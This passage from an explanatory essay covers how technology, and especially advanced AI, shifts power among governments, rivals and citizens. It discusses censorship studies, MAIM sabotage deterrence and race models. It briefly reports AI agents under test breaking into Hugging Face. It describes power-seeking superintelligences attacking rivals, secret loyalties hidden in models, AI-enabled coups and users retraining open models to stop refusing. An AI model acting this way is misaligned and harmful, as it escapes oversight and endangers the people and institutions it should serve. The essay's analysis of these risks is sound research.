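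People can also lose trust in a government without gaining a democracy. In 33 European democracies, the share of people with 3G in an average region rose from 37 to 90 percent over the decade. Across 102 elections, this rise reduced governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists also lost votes when they were in government. So in these countries 3G seems to have hurt whoever was in office, which may be good or bad for democracy depending on who replaces them.

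Censorship might still fail if people could get round it easily. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and following them for 18 months. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports 1,400 students, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* reports 1,800.

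Access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive news. Some were also encouraged with quizzes that, according to Lantern, a site that summarises research on censorship, paid $2.50 each and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The payments stopped after four months, but these students kept reading foreign news, spending 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students with access alone, and 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid $4.50 a month to keep the service. The median student in the encouraged group moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs and behaviour. Students in this group became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and more of them planned to leave China.

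The students passed on only a little of what they had learned. Suppose 5 in every 100 students look for foreign news, each leads 0.1 others on average to do the same, and those students have the same effect in turn. The total is 5/(1 − 0.1), or about 5.6 in 100. If each led 0.9 others, the total would be 50. Chen and Yang conclude from a model fitted to their results that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens got uncensored access. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had treated censorship as a matter of supply and needed to think about demand as well.

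The experiment covered elite students in a fairly calm period. Demand for news might rise sharply in a crisis, when people have an urgent reason to want the truth. The experiment also measured opinions, and students who think less of their government are still far from being able to remove it. Even so, the forecast that the internet would favour democracy depended on people wanting the news, finding it, believing it, sharing it and acting on it together. The evidence from Beijing suggests that people often don't want the news in the first place.

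### How specific a forecast can be

Each extra step makes a forecast less likely to be right. If a forecast needs four things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, it has a 41 percent chance of coming true. Orwell needed only a step or two to get from expensive bombs to great powers that could not conquer each other. His further forecast, that subject peoples would be left without hope, also required the bomb to be useful against rebels, empires to stay worth keeping, and the great powers not to arm each other's enemies.

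A reasonable forecast therefore covers which actors will gain or lose, what they will be tempted to do about it, under what conditions and over how long. "The internet will favour democracy" leaves out nearly all of this. A better forecast in 2005 would have been that corrupt governments which leave mobile internet uncensored will lose some public confidence within ten years of its arrival. This is narrower, but someone could have worked it out from how easy it is to copy information, and it would have been right. Readers could also have seen from it that governments had a reason to censor.

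Even a correct forecast of this kind is of little use for predicting how democratic any one country will be. Bentzen and colleagues found a six-point difference between irrigated and rain-fed countries. If scores within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of six points, a randomly chosen irrigated country would still be more democratic than a randomly chosen rain-fed one about a quarter of the time.

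## Advanced AI and the balance between states and other armed groups

Orwell asked how hard the atomic bomb was to make. A leading AI model is very expensive to train, but a trained one costs almost nothing to copy. The expense of training favours a few rich states and companies, while cheap copying helps everyone else, including criminals and insurgents. Advanced AI could therefore lead to one dominant power, to several powers that can't defeat one another, or to a world where small groups can do so much damage that nobody is safe. The outcome depends largely on how quickly others catch up with the leader and whether they can defend themselves in the meantime.

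### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Few governments and no insurgents can keep up with that growth. At that rate, anyone who can spend only a hundredth as much as the leader is spending what the leader spent about 5.3 years ago (ln 100 / ln 2.4).

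But the cost of training a model with any given ability falls as developers find better methods and chips improve. Suppose a model that can plan a serious cyberattack costs a billion dollars to train today, and that cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, training an equally good model would cost about $12 million, which a large criminal gang could afford. The high initial cost would then give the leaders a few years' head start but wouldn't keep others out for good.

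Copying can shorten the wait. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run, and a developer who publishes them, as the makers of open models do, gives it to everyone. But running a model still takes chips. If each copy needs a $300,000 server, a gang with $3 million can run ten copies and a state with $30 billion can run 100,000. The gang's AI hacker may be as good as any of the state's, but the state has ten thousand times as many. The number of copies matters a lot for searching all of a country's software for flaws, and much less for designing a single pathogen.

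Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier works, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Two months later, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates depend on which abilities the tests cover. The lag in military power could be much longer, because companies and governments may have better models that they haven't released, and an army also needs chips, weapons, trained people and access to its targets. However, a single theft of model weights could quickly remove most of that lag.

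Advanced AI will probably help small groups with cyberattacks first, because a cyberattack needs no factory or army. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. AI systems can therefore already attack real organisations without a person directing each step.

AI won't necessarily help attackers overall. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, more searching eventually favours the defender, and AI makes searching easier for both sides. But each system stays vulnerable until its owner installs the repair. Suppose an attacker and a software company both find a flaw on Monday, and the company issues a repair on Tuesday. A bank that installs it the same day is exposed for one day, while a hospital that takes three months to install it is exposed that whole time. AI could make the best-run organisations safer than they are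 now while leaving the others vulnerable to anyone with an open model.

### When a lead becomes a winning attack

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. A superintelligence is an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their model covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, but states racing to build such systems face much the same timing problem.

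The leader is the first system able to plan an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The rival reaches the same stage later, after a lag, and only then starts to build a defence. The leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 6 months to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes 4. With a lag of 4 months, the defence is ready after 8 months and the leader wins. With a lag of 1 month, the defence is ready after 5 months and the attack comes too late. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how long either task would take.

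The condition favours the attacker. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag lets the leader win. The rival can attack too, but it succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. With the numbers above, it always fails. The time the systems take to reach the dangerous stage doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for both. Gradual progress therefore doesn't protect the rival unless it also shortens the lag or slows the attack.

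Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to use the model when the times are uncertain. In one example, someone assigns probabilities based on an expected lag of months and attacks and defences that take only days. The probability that one system disables the other is then at least 92 percent. That figure follows from the assumed lag and is not a forecast.

Suppose each of the three times in this example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 months. The leader's chance of success is then about 72 percent with an expected lag of 4 months and 39 percent with an expected lag of 1 month. Whether those odds are good enough depends on how bad failure would be. If victory is worth 10 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 6 and a failed attack is worth 0, the leader gains by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 60 percent. If the rival could retaliate after a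 failed attack, making failure worth −14, the leader would need a chance above 83 percent, which even the longer lag doesn't provide. If a failed attack left the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

More rivals make domination harder, because the leader has to defeat all of them. A leader with a 72 percent chance of beating each of three rivals has only a 37 percent chance of beating all three if the results are independent. The results may not be independent, since a method that works against one rival may also work against the others. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that may be behind has reason to build a defence first, because its own attack could come too late to save it.

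The model fits nuclear-armed states less well. Its rival starts with no defence, but Russia and China already have weapons that could destroy an attacker's cities. Even with a lead in AI, the United States could disable these weapons only if it could find nearly all of the two countries' submarines and mobile missiles, or block the orders to launch. A superintelligence might find a way, but it would probably need new sensors and weapons, which take time to build and test. Until then, the harm from a failed attack would far outweigh any gain from a successful one. A lead in AI should therefore give a state power over countries without nuclear weapons much sooner than over countries with them.

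Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. In their example, each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single system would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would, and people could ally with those systems. They concede that constant fighting among the systems could do people great harm. The example requires the systems' values to vary independently. If every developer used the same faulty training method, even a large population might contain no allies.

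### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the polarity model, a lagging state can do little except build a defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that it would instead sabotage the leader's project. Rivals would want to stop the project because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them. They could recruit insiders to spoil a training run, hack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter every state from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already exists among the leading AI powers.

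Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear retaliation deters even though it comes after the attack, but sabotage has to come before an AI project succeeds, because afterwards other states may be unable to respond. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of preventive attack, which works only if states can detect a rival's project in time.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a successful bid and lose 5 if rivals sabotaged it. The bid has no expected gain if rivals have at least a two-thirds chance (10/15) of stopping it. If they detect 80 percent of bids in time and sabotage stops 80 percent of those, they stop 64 percent in all, which is slightly too few to deter the state. If both rates are 90 percent, they stop 81 percent, which is enough.

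The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose the rival would lose 10 if the leader completed its bid, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 8. But if sabotage has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 100, the expected loss from war is 10. The rival does better to hold back, and a leader who knows this can go ahead. If the chance of war is only 5 percent, the expected loss from war falls to 5, and the threat is credible again.

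Critics attack MAIM at each of these points. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project. If a state with a six-month lead loses three months' work, it is still three months ahead, so its rivals have to attack again and risk war each time.

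According to the essay, intelligence gathering would probably also be too unreliable. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are being used to design medicines or train a superintelligence. A state could also spread a project over many sites, or get ahead through better methods without putting up new buildings that could be photographed.

There is also no obvious red line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems do nearly all the research on their successors, because progress might then become very fast. But a laboratory that has automated half its research may look the same from outside as one that has automated all of it. The American think tank CNAS (2026) divides the rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. MAIM requires action in the second phase, but CNAS warns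 that AGI's arrival might be gradual and unobservable, in which case the two sides might not know which phase they were in.

Mistakes could then cause the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that one state mistakes an ordinary project for a bid, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years is about 40 percent. The owner of a training run might also blame a rival for a failure caused by a software fault.

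Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states should explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These measures would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. But inspections could also show who was ahead, and in the polarity model a leader that is sure of its position is more likely to attack.

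Defending a data centre can undermine MAIM, much as an anti-missile system around cities can undermine nuclear deterrence. If better guards and software cut the success rate of sabotage from 90 percent to 50 percent, rivals that detect 90 percent of bids will stop only 45 percent of them, and a bid becomes worthwhile. But a company also has good reasons to guard its models against ordinary thieves, and rivals can't easily tell this from preparation for a bid. The two states may therefore end up in something like Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

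MAIM can be an equilibrium if bids for AI dominance are large and visible, sabotage works, the risk of war is small, and both sides agree on what would provoke an attack. It is hard to test whether this equilibrium already exists. If no state has bombed a rival's data centre, the threat may have deterred every serious bid, or no state may have made a bid that a rival thought worth going to war over.

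### RAND's model of the race

Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) reaches a bleaker result from a similar starting point. Its first model works like the one-off version of the raiding game, with the United States and China as the neighbours. Both economies grow most if the two states cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. An earlier RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the same kind of game.

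Under MAIM, sabotage seldom happens because the fear of it prevents bids. A rival attacks only in response to a bid, so a state that holds back is safe. In Root's first model, both states commit sabotage. The model is a one-off game in which neither state can make its conduct depend on what the other has done, so holding back doesn't protect a state. MAIM's supporters therefore need to show that states would refrain from cheap and deniable sabotage until a rival made a bid.

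Repeated meetings helped the neighbours keep the peace, but Root finds that repetition makes the competition between the two states worse, as do the "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce and the option of striking first. The raiding game suggests how a race could weaken the usual benefits of repetition. Suppose the payoffs are still 6 a year for cooperation and 2 for mutual sabotage, but sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 30 because it brings a wonder weapon within reach. The weight on next year must then be at least (30 − 6)/(30 − 2) ≈ 0.86 for cooperation to last, so a weight of 0.9 is just enough. If there is also a one in ten chance each year that some breakthrough will end the rivalry whatever the two states do, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and cooperation fails, because states that expect the race to end soon have less to lose from a ruined relationship.

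Root's last model adds dangers that both states share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and the loss of control over them. He finds that these could make cooperation possible. In the raiding game's original payoffs, a lone saboteur gets 8 and his victim 0. If each state that competes adds a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 3, a state that competes alone gets 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 it gets when both cooperate. If its rival competes, it gets 2 − 6 = −4 from competing as well and 0 − 3 = −3 from holding back. Each state therefore does better by cooperating, whatever its rival does. If the danger lowers payoffs by only 1, competing is the better choice in both cases.

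The result depends on how dangerous governments believe the race is. It also depends on the danger coming from the race itself. If a government thinks a lead would give it time to make its systems safe, it may respond to the same danger by speeding up. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make relations between the nuclear powers more stable if it shortened the period in which neither side knew how strong the other was. Fearon would expect the worst miscalculations during that period.

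### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Washington summit later that month ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

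The U.S. and China have a plan for a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

Such a channel would help most with false alarms. If a system that had escaped from an American test broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The United States could call quickly and share technical records showing that the break-in was an accident. A denial alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

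Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep people in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. He also said this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

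VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says more generally that Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

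Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

By the end of November 2026, the talks had therefore addressed the risk of accidental war but done almost nothing about the race. A rule that a person must approve an attack doesn't reduce the gains from building a superintelligence first. The chip limits are meant to keep China behind, which in the polarity model means lengthening the lag. If they work, they make an American attack more likely to succeed, which gives China more reason to consider sabotage even if the United States has no intention of attacking.

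### If mass destruction becomes cheap

Two nuclear powers could deter each other perfectly and still be in danger from a few people with a laboratory. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Nuclear weapons turned out to be harder to make than that, but nobody knew this beforehand, and a later discovery in biology or AI might make mass destruction easy.

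Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom didn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

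Deterrence fails against the few people who want mass death. Fearon's condition for peace assumes that both sides count the damage from fighting as a loss, but these people count it as a gain.

Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion, that is 800 people, and if each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any year, there would be about eight attacks a year. To reduce this to one a century, the police would have to stop all but one in 800 attacks, and they would have to do so nearly everywhere. If governments ruling 95 percent of the world's people stopped every attack and the rest stopped none, 40 potential attackers would remain, enough for an attack every two and a half years. Technology this destructive and this cheap would rule out any arrangement without extremely thorough policing, including today's, in which sovereign states each police their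 own territory as they see fit.

Bostrom also describes a vulnerability that comes from states, the "safe first strike", which can arise when missiles can't survive an attack. Better policing of individuals wouldn't help, and he thinks a solution would require effective global governance.

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a device that everyone would wear and that would send pictures and sound to monitoring stations. Whoever ran such a system could also use it to find every dissident, and critics object that it could produce a permanent tyranny. This danger is serious because the surveillance that stops terrorists would also stop revolutions. Bostrom acknowledges the risk, and he doesn't recommend building the system on the mere chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis might be true.

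One reply is that mass destruction may never become that easy. A model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the maker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues would add barriers by keeping advanced chips from terrorists, guarding the weights of dangerous models and training models to refuse dangerous requests. If such barriers cut each person's yearly chance of success from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the world would still suffer a catastrophic attack about every twelve years, instead of eight a year. Open models also make two of these barriers much weaker, because anyone can download the weights and users can retrain a model to stop refusing.

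Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different reply in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that favour defence, such as air filters, early detection of epidemics and software that is hard to hack. He calls the approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. If protection is cheap enough for everyone to have, people don't need a powerful authority to watch their neighbours. His example of how easier defence affects politics is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent and govern themselves.

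A defence doesn't have to be perfect to work, but one that is slightly weaker than necessary may fail badly. For example, an epidemic grows quickly if each infected person infects three others. If filters and ultraviolet lamps in buildings prevent 70 percent of those infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, no matter who started it or whether they are caught. If the filters and lamps prevent only 60 percent, each person infects 1.2 others and the disease keeps spreading.

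An air filter in a restaurant also protects people the customers meet later, but the restaurant earns nothing from protecting them, so owners left to themselves will buy too few filters. Governments could pay for filters or require them, as they do with sprinklers and clean water. This takes far less state power than watching everybody, though more than Buterin's decentralised ideal might suggest.

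Defensive research can also help attackers, since a system that finds software flaws to repair them can also find them for break-ins. Developers can give defenders early access, but open models trail by only months, so that head start may be shorter than the time a hospital needs to install repairs. There is hardly any defence against a nuclear explosion that research could speed up, so a world where nuclear weapons were truly easy to make would still need Bostrom's policing. Buterin's proposal also conflicts with MAIM, because secure software would protect data centres as well as hospitals, making a rival's AI project harder to sabotage.

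Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for the United States: make the country more resilient and prepare it to counter rapidly changing AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A state can do this without an agreement with its rivals and without knowing who is ahead. That makes it safer than MAIM, which requires good intelligence about a rival's most secret project. But it may not be enough if the leader can prepare an attack before anyone else can prepare a defence.

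## Advanced AI and the dependence of governments on their people

Being hard to attack from abroad doesn't protect a country's people from their own government. Their main protection has been that rulers need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Oil lets some rulers do without most taxpayers, but those rulers still need officials and police. AI might replace these people too. Mass democracy would then stay viable only if no one with the power to end it would gain from ending it.

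Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, and elections limit the ruling group to 40 of them. If the group cancelled elections, it could take 60 percent of whatever the country still produced. If people then refused to work and output fell to 50, the group would get only 30, so it does better to hold the elections. If AI systems did most of the work, the same refusal by equally angry and united people might cut output only to 90. The group would then get 54 and would gain by cancelling elections. In this example, a refusal to work protects elections only if it cuts output by at least a third.

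### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The intelligence curse* that governments and companies look after people largely because people make money for them. Suppose a state spends 10 on education and health, which raises workers' output by 30. A 40 percent tax on the extra output brings in 12, so the state gains 2. If automation cuts the extra output to 10, the tax brings in only 4 and the state loses 6. The spending pays for itself only if it raises output by at least 10/0.4 = 25, so the state no longer has a fiscal motive for it.

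This can happen even if the state is rich. If taxes on AI companies brought in another 100, the state could easily afford the schools, but it would still lose 6 on them. Some parents will always want a human teacher, but The Intelligence Curse argues that this gives no one a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine expect dependence on AI revenue to be worse than dependence on oil. An oil state still needs some workers and officials, and it has a reason to develop its people's skills before the oil runs out or demand falls, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. A government that lived on AI revenue would have no such deadline.

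AI may be a less dependable source of government income than oil, though. A company with a leading model can lose its customers to a cheaper model within months, so competition could pass much of the gain to the firms that use AI and to their customers. AI companies would then have less taxable profit. But this wouldn't restore the state's motive to invest in workers, who would still produce little that it could tax.

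The arithmetic rests on an unstated assumption that the ruler maximises revenue and doesn't answer to voters. Voters also count the income they keep. When the gain in output is 10, the treasury gets back 4 and the workers keep 6, so the country breaks even. A ruler who cares only about revenue stops spending once the gain falls below 25. Voters who pay for the spending and benefit from it would stop only below 10, and perhaps not even then, since people also want to be healthy for reasons other than money. When the gain is between 10 and 25, the voters would keep the spending and the ruler would cut it, so the result depends on which of them decides.

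Drago and Laine accept part of this. They write that powerful people also care about those who can remove them, by voting or by revolt, and that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. But autocrats can fear removal even when they don't depend on their people for revenue. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one man had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109.

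The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a state with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and defeat it with cheap drones. If they are right, people who have lost their economic value can rely only on the vote.

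Drago and Laine also think that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind countries that didn't. If countries competed only on economic growth, this would probably take a long time. If the tax slowed growth by one percentage point a year, the country's economy would take about 70 years to become half the size of a rival economy that started out equal. Voters could keep up the payments for decades unless the rival used its lead to build better weapons first.

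### Institutions that stop needing people

The intelligence curse works through a ruler's budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that no ruler has to plan. A tax office replaces its inspectors with software because it is cheaper, a ministry asks an AI system to draft its rules because the system is faster, and an army buys autonomous drones because its rival has them. Each decision may be sensible, but together they remove the people who could have objected, leaked a document or refused an order.

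They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is unplanned, and arises because institutions can't run without people. For example, wages make up about 60 percent of American national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy serves human wants without anyone having to organise it that way. Companies make what people will buy, and people can buy it because companies need their work. If most income went to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

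People could lose influence this way while growing richer. They might still vote, but their representatives would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Wages may not fall early enough to warn people. In one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, based on earlier economic simulations, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete.

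The argument depends on competition, as Dafoe's theory does, so it applies more strongly to institutions that face more of it. A company that keeps expensive human managers can go bankrupt, and an army that insists on human pilots can lose a war, but a parliament that debates slowly has no competitor ready to replace it. A country could therefore keep human judges and legislators without giving up much, although they would have less power if everything they governed ran without people.

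Automation may also make governments dependent on AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks a few companies could come to control so much of the world's cognitive work that cutting off a country would be equivalent to a national strike. Its government would then have to bargain with the companies as earlier governments bargained with workers. Carvalho also argues that once elites no longer needed an educated workforce, they would have reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

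### Seizing power without accomplices

A president who wants to stay in office past his term needs soldiers and officials to obey him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Such a coup could happen long before AI replaces most workers, because it requires only enough AI to defeat or do without the army and police.

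Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and the system also has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the copies will probably all act alike, so the chance that they all obey rises to about 90 percent.

The same uniformity could also prevent a coup. If developers have reliably trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse, and a plotter can't bribe or frighten a few of them into joining him. So the risk of a coup depends heavily on who decides which orders the system will obey and whether anyone else can check.

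Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to those leaders. They also worry that someone could build a secret loyalty into a system during training, and that it might stay hidden until the system was running an army. Their third worry is that a small group might have sole access to the best models for planning and hacking. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power, even the head of the company that made them. They also want independent experts to examine models for hidden loyalties, and more than one institution to have access to the strongest models.

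Control of the army has not always been enough to hold power. In March 1920, nationalist officers and politicians seized Berlin and declared a new government. Workers called a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out its orders, and the coup collapsed within a week. Replacing the soldiers with obedient machines would not have saved the coup unless machines could also have run the ministries, trams and power stations. Gradually replacing workers and officials with machines would therefore make a sudden seizure of power easier to sustain, even if nobody replaced them for that purpose.

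### Too strong a state, or too weak a one

The danger in all of these arguments is that a state, or the people who control it, becomes too strong. But a free society can also end because its state is too weak. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and neither dominates the other. They call each kind of state a Leviathan, after the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's book. A "shackled" Leviathan can enforce laws but must answer to its people. A "despotic" one doesn't have to answer to them, and an "absent" one can't enforce much at all.

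*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AGI could give the state far better surveillance, or it could give companies and other private groups abilities that the state can't match, so that people stop treating the state's authority as legitimate. Much would depend on how agencies automated decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, and on whether citizens could still affect policy.

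Suppose the state has a strength of 6 and society a strength of 5, and a country stays in the corridor as long as neither is more than 1.5 times as strong as the other. If AI makes only the state 50 percent stronger, the strengths become 9 and 5, and the country becomes despotic. If AI makes both 50 percent stronger, the strengths become 9 and 7.5, and the country stays free. If AI doubles only the strength of private groups, the strengths become 6 and 10, and the state loses control. To predict the outcome, we therefore need to know how much AI strengthens society as well as the state.

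Nobody has a reliable way to measure these strengths. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score countries over time. It gives Colombia in 2019 about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, and the Democratic Republic of Congo about 3.2 for each. In its scores, China leaves the corridor after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The results largely agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but this is weak confirmation because the models had presumably learned about their book in training. The paper also describes Congolese state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not take over the country until 1965.

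The idea of a balance between state and society also leaves out conflict within society. A company with AGI might be strong enough to defy the government while ordinary people were too weak to resist either. The country could look balanced on a chart of state and social power even though most of its people had lost their influence.

### What surveillance and persuasion can already do

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues combined news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

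To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that usually increases unrest increased it less in places that had invested more in the technology. In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies produced about 50% more software products than before, including products for private customers. Repression and the AI industry therefore seem to have helped each other grow.

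The weather comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the cameras. A city that bought them may have improved its policing in other ways at the same time, and news reports miss some protests. Police also still have to arrest the people the cameras identify. The study therefore supports the claim that AI helps autocrats control their people, but it doesn't show that they can do so without a human police force.

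A government could also keep elections and change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs a majority for whichever of two policies it prefers, and whose preference may change. Suppose getting the policy it prefers is worth 1 to the elite, and changing the minds of a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². If 70 percent of people support the policy the elite opposes, moving opinion to an even split costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, the most the elite would spend. If only 60 percent support it, the cost is 0.25.

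An elite that may change its mind therefore prefers a divided public, because a little persuasion can then produce a majority for either policy. In the model, a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and opinion reaches that split sooner when persuasion is easier.

Two opposed elites that take turns in power may behave differently from a single elite, because a divided public is also cheap for the rival to win over. The elite in power can protect its policy by raising support to 70 percent, since reversing the policy would then cost the rival more than it would gain. But if AI cuts the cost of persuasion to 4*x*², moving even a unanimous public to an even split costs only 4 × 0.5² = 1, so no majority protects the policy. In Kunievsky's calculations for a long rivalry, opinion then moves towards an even split, as it does with a single elite.

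Kunievsky's results come from a model, not from data about real elites. The model also assumes that whoever governs has much more influence over opinion than the opposition does. If both sides could use the same tools, their efforts might partly cancel out.

There is better evidence that AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training the models to persuade made them considerably more effective, while tailoring arguments to each listener made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results support Kunievsky's assumption that persuasion is getting cheaper, but not the common fear that the main danger is messages tailored to each voter.

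### What has happened to jobs so far

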